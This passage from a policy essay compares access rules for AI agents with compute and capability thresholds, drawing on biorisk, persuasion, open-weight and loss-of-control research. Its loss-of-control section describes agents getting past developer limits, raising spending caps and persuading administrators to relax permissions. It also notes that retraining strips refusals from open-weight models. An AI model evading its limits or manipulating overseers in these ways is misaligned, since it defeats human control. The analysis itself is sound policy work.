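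The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions, and the models are now more than a year old.

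The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. A law-abiding supplier could refuse to sell them, so this harm may still depend on someone's permission. But a law on AI agents wouldn't cover a person's permission to buy biological materials. The available safeguard on the AI side is to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, and a developer has to test what the model knows to decide whether it needs that safeguard.

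### Persuasion by text

An AI also needs no tools to persuade people, and the evidence of an AI advantage is much stronger here. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them.

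The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

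In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking to a stranger, and few people would spend that long on an unsolicited message.

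Access rules can address part of this risk. Someone who wants an AI to write to a million strangers needs accounts on a messaging service, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication and verification systems still control access to such platforms. A platform could require agents to identify themselves and limit how many people they contact. But these rules would not affect conversations that people start themselves. Hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week, and some discuss politics with it.

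In the experiment, shorter and slower replies removed the AI's advantage over the best debaters, which suggests that this limit would work in those conversations too. A developer could impose it without restricting any tool, but it would also make the chatbot much worse at explaining a contract or writing code. The developer would therefore probably want to apply it only to political conversations, which the AI would have to recognise reliably.

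### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could disrupt the espionage campaign because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its business partners control. It would have had no accounts to ban if the attackers had privately run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A person who runs such a model privately chooses its tools, decides whether to keep any monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

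How much open-weight models weaken limits on closed models, whose weights companies keep private, depends on how far they lag behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The average difference in scores is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is longer for cyber abilities, at six to seven months in the October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The leading open-weight model on that measure is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

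These lags are measured in test scores, and a model that catches up on tests may still do worse on a long, untidy job such as breaking into a bank. But they give a rough idea of how much time a developer gains by restricting its customers. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so if the cyber lag stayed the same, an open-weight model with similar scores would arrive in March or April 2027. Defenders could use those months to fix flaws, but after that OpenAI's restriction on Astra's cyber abilities would offer much less protection.

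Compute thresholds can miss open-weight models too. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold and far below the one in the three US state laws. That is little more than a quarter of the estimate for the original GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. So the fact that access rules miss open-weight models isn't a good reason to rely on compute thresholds instead.

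One advantage of a capability threshold here is that it can apply before release. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in testing can decide not to publish the model's parameters, which nobody can reliably take back once they are public. A country could require its own developers to run such tests, but the requirement wouldn't bind a company abroad.

Access rules still work for organisations that intend to follow the law. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can give it read-only access to appointments, and an inspector can check this as easily as with a closed model.

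### Limits as a defence against loss of control

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for events that do great damage, up to human extinction, and are difficult or impossible to contain, so they don't count a deleted database. They took 12 concrete scenarios from earlier writing and plotted them by severity and persistence. Eight would be containable, possibly at great cost, and four would not.

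Their case for access limits starts from what researchers don't know. Stix and colleagues would ideally base safeguards on the abilities and tendencies that could make an AI system uncontrollable. But there is no agreement on which abilities those are, which smaller skills they consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Several moderate abilities might also be dangerous together, and a separate threshold for each would miss that. A government can restrict the model's surroundings without waiting for answers, so they recommend looking at:

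- **Deployment context**, meaning what the system is for and where it works. An AI that transcribes old military documents is much less dangerous than one that helps to select targets. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.
- **Affordances**, meaning what the system is technically able to reach and use, such as an email server or a cloud account. An AI that can create cloud accounts might give itself more computing power.
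- **Permissions**, meaning what the system may do with those affordances. It might be able to open a social media site to read posts, for example, but not be allowed to publish any.

For each affordance, a company would ask whether the task needs it and what else it makes possible. It would then use permissions to limit any it couldn't remove. It should repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

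Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts believe limits like these are enough. They think catastrophic scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap its computing power and credit, restrict its access, and shut it down. Geopolitechs contrasts them with US experts who worry that an agent could get around resource limits, for instance by earning money in online markets. It doesn't name the experts on either side, so it is hard to tell how common these views are.

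The Chinese argument is right that an agent can't spend money it doesn't have. But a spending cap works only if the agent can't raise it, and in 2026 agents repeatedly got past limits that their developers had thought secure. Shutting an agent down also requires someone to notice the problem in time.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits they propose to weaken as agents become more useful, because companies and governments will want to give agents more access, especially if their rivals already have. A much more advanced system might also get around the limits or persuade people to relax them.

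The persuasion experiments make that last possibility more plausible. Most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months, but an agent asking for a password needs someone to agree only once. The experiments didn't test requests like this, though. The AI was instructed to persuade, and an administrator who knows the security rules may be harder to persuade than a survey participant with no stake in the policy. A company could also require two people to approve any new permission and prevent the agent from contacting one of them.

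If the limits do weaken, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a catastrophe as soon as something goes wrong. They think it highly likely that something eventually would go wrong. Even a system with the right goals can malfunction, and each change to its abilities or permissions creates another chance for it to do so.

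This part of their argument is theoretical, and it doesn't show that disaster is close to certain. Repeated exposure makes disaster nearly certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If the risk were 1 percent in the first year and halved each year after, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2 percent. If it stayed at 1 percent a year, the total would pass 63 percent within a century. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether safeguards can improve faster than agents gain abilities and access. Stix and colleagues allow for this, and recommend monitoring, testing before deployment and emergency plans alongside the access limits.

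### Replace thresholds, add to them, or connect the two

Access rules could replace thresholds on size and capability, work alongside them, or vary in strictness with a model's capability. These three positions don't depend on the same premises.

| Position | What it needs | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules replace thresholds | Premises 3, 4 and 5 in full | Harms that need no permission, and people who ignore the rules |
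| Access rules supplement thresholds | Premises 3 and 4 for some deployments | Gaps between two separate sets of rules |
| Capability sets the strictness of access rules | Premises 3 and 4 for some deployments, and a rough measure of capability | Getting reliable test results to every deployer |

The case for replacing thresholds with access rules depends above all on premise 5. If access rules covered every risk that matters, thresholds would be redundant even if size and capability were easy to measure. But if access rules miss serious risks, the flaws in thresholds (premises 1 and 2) show only that those risks need some other kind of rule.

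A supporter of replacement could narrow the list of risks. A privacy regulator cares mostly about leaks, and a bank regulator about bad payments and lost records. These risks pass through permissions that a regulated company controls, so replacement is reasonable for both regulators, although neither relied on compute thresholds to begin with. A legislature worried about engineered viruses or state-backed hackers can't narrow its list this way.

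Using access rules to supplement thresholds requires much less to be true. Harm has to depend on access in enough cases to make the rules worthwhile, and companies have to be able to enforce them in those cases. Supporters don't need premise 5, but they have to reject the strongest form of premises 1 and 2, since thresholds that measured nothing useful would not be worth keeping. Stix and colleagues hold roughly this view and describe their limits as "complementary" to work on capabilities.

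Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule appointments. Under this approach, the hospital would limit the agent to the appointment system, and the developer of the underlying model would test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Each could do its part without knowing much about the other's. But if the developer replaced the model with one far better at breaking out of isolated environments, the agent's permissions would stay the same, and neither set of rules would require the hospital to strengthen the isolation.

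Tying strictness to capability would close that gap. The stronger model might need live monitoring and a sealed network even though its job hadn't changed. This position amends premise 3 by attributing harm to autonomy, access and capability together. It also requires premise 2 to be false, at least for broad categories. A regulator would need to know whether a model belonged in an ordinary sandbox or a much stronger one, but wouldn't need an exact score. FedScoop's authority ladder already does a version of this by requiring a capability evaluation for the most powerful permissions.

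In practice, the people who set permissions rarely run the tests. The hospital would need a rating from the developer or an outside laboratory, and someone would have to revise it when a better harness drew out new abilities. A rating that was too low would leave the hospital with weak isolation and false confidence. Small organisations might also struggle to meet the strictest level, which would push them towards less capable models, though these may be good enough for scheduling appointments.

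A model can give dangerous advice even under the strictest limits on its tools, so a capability-based system would also have to cover what the model may answer and who may use it. OpenAI limited both Astra's network access and who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. The limit on users would not have worked if OpenAI had published the model's parameters.
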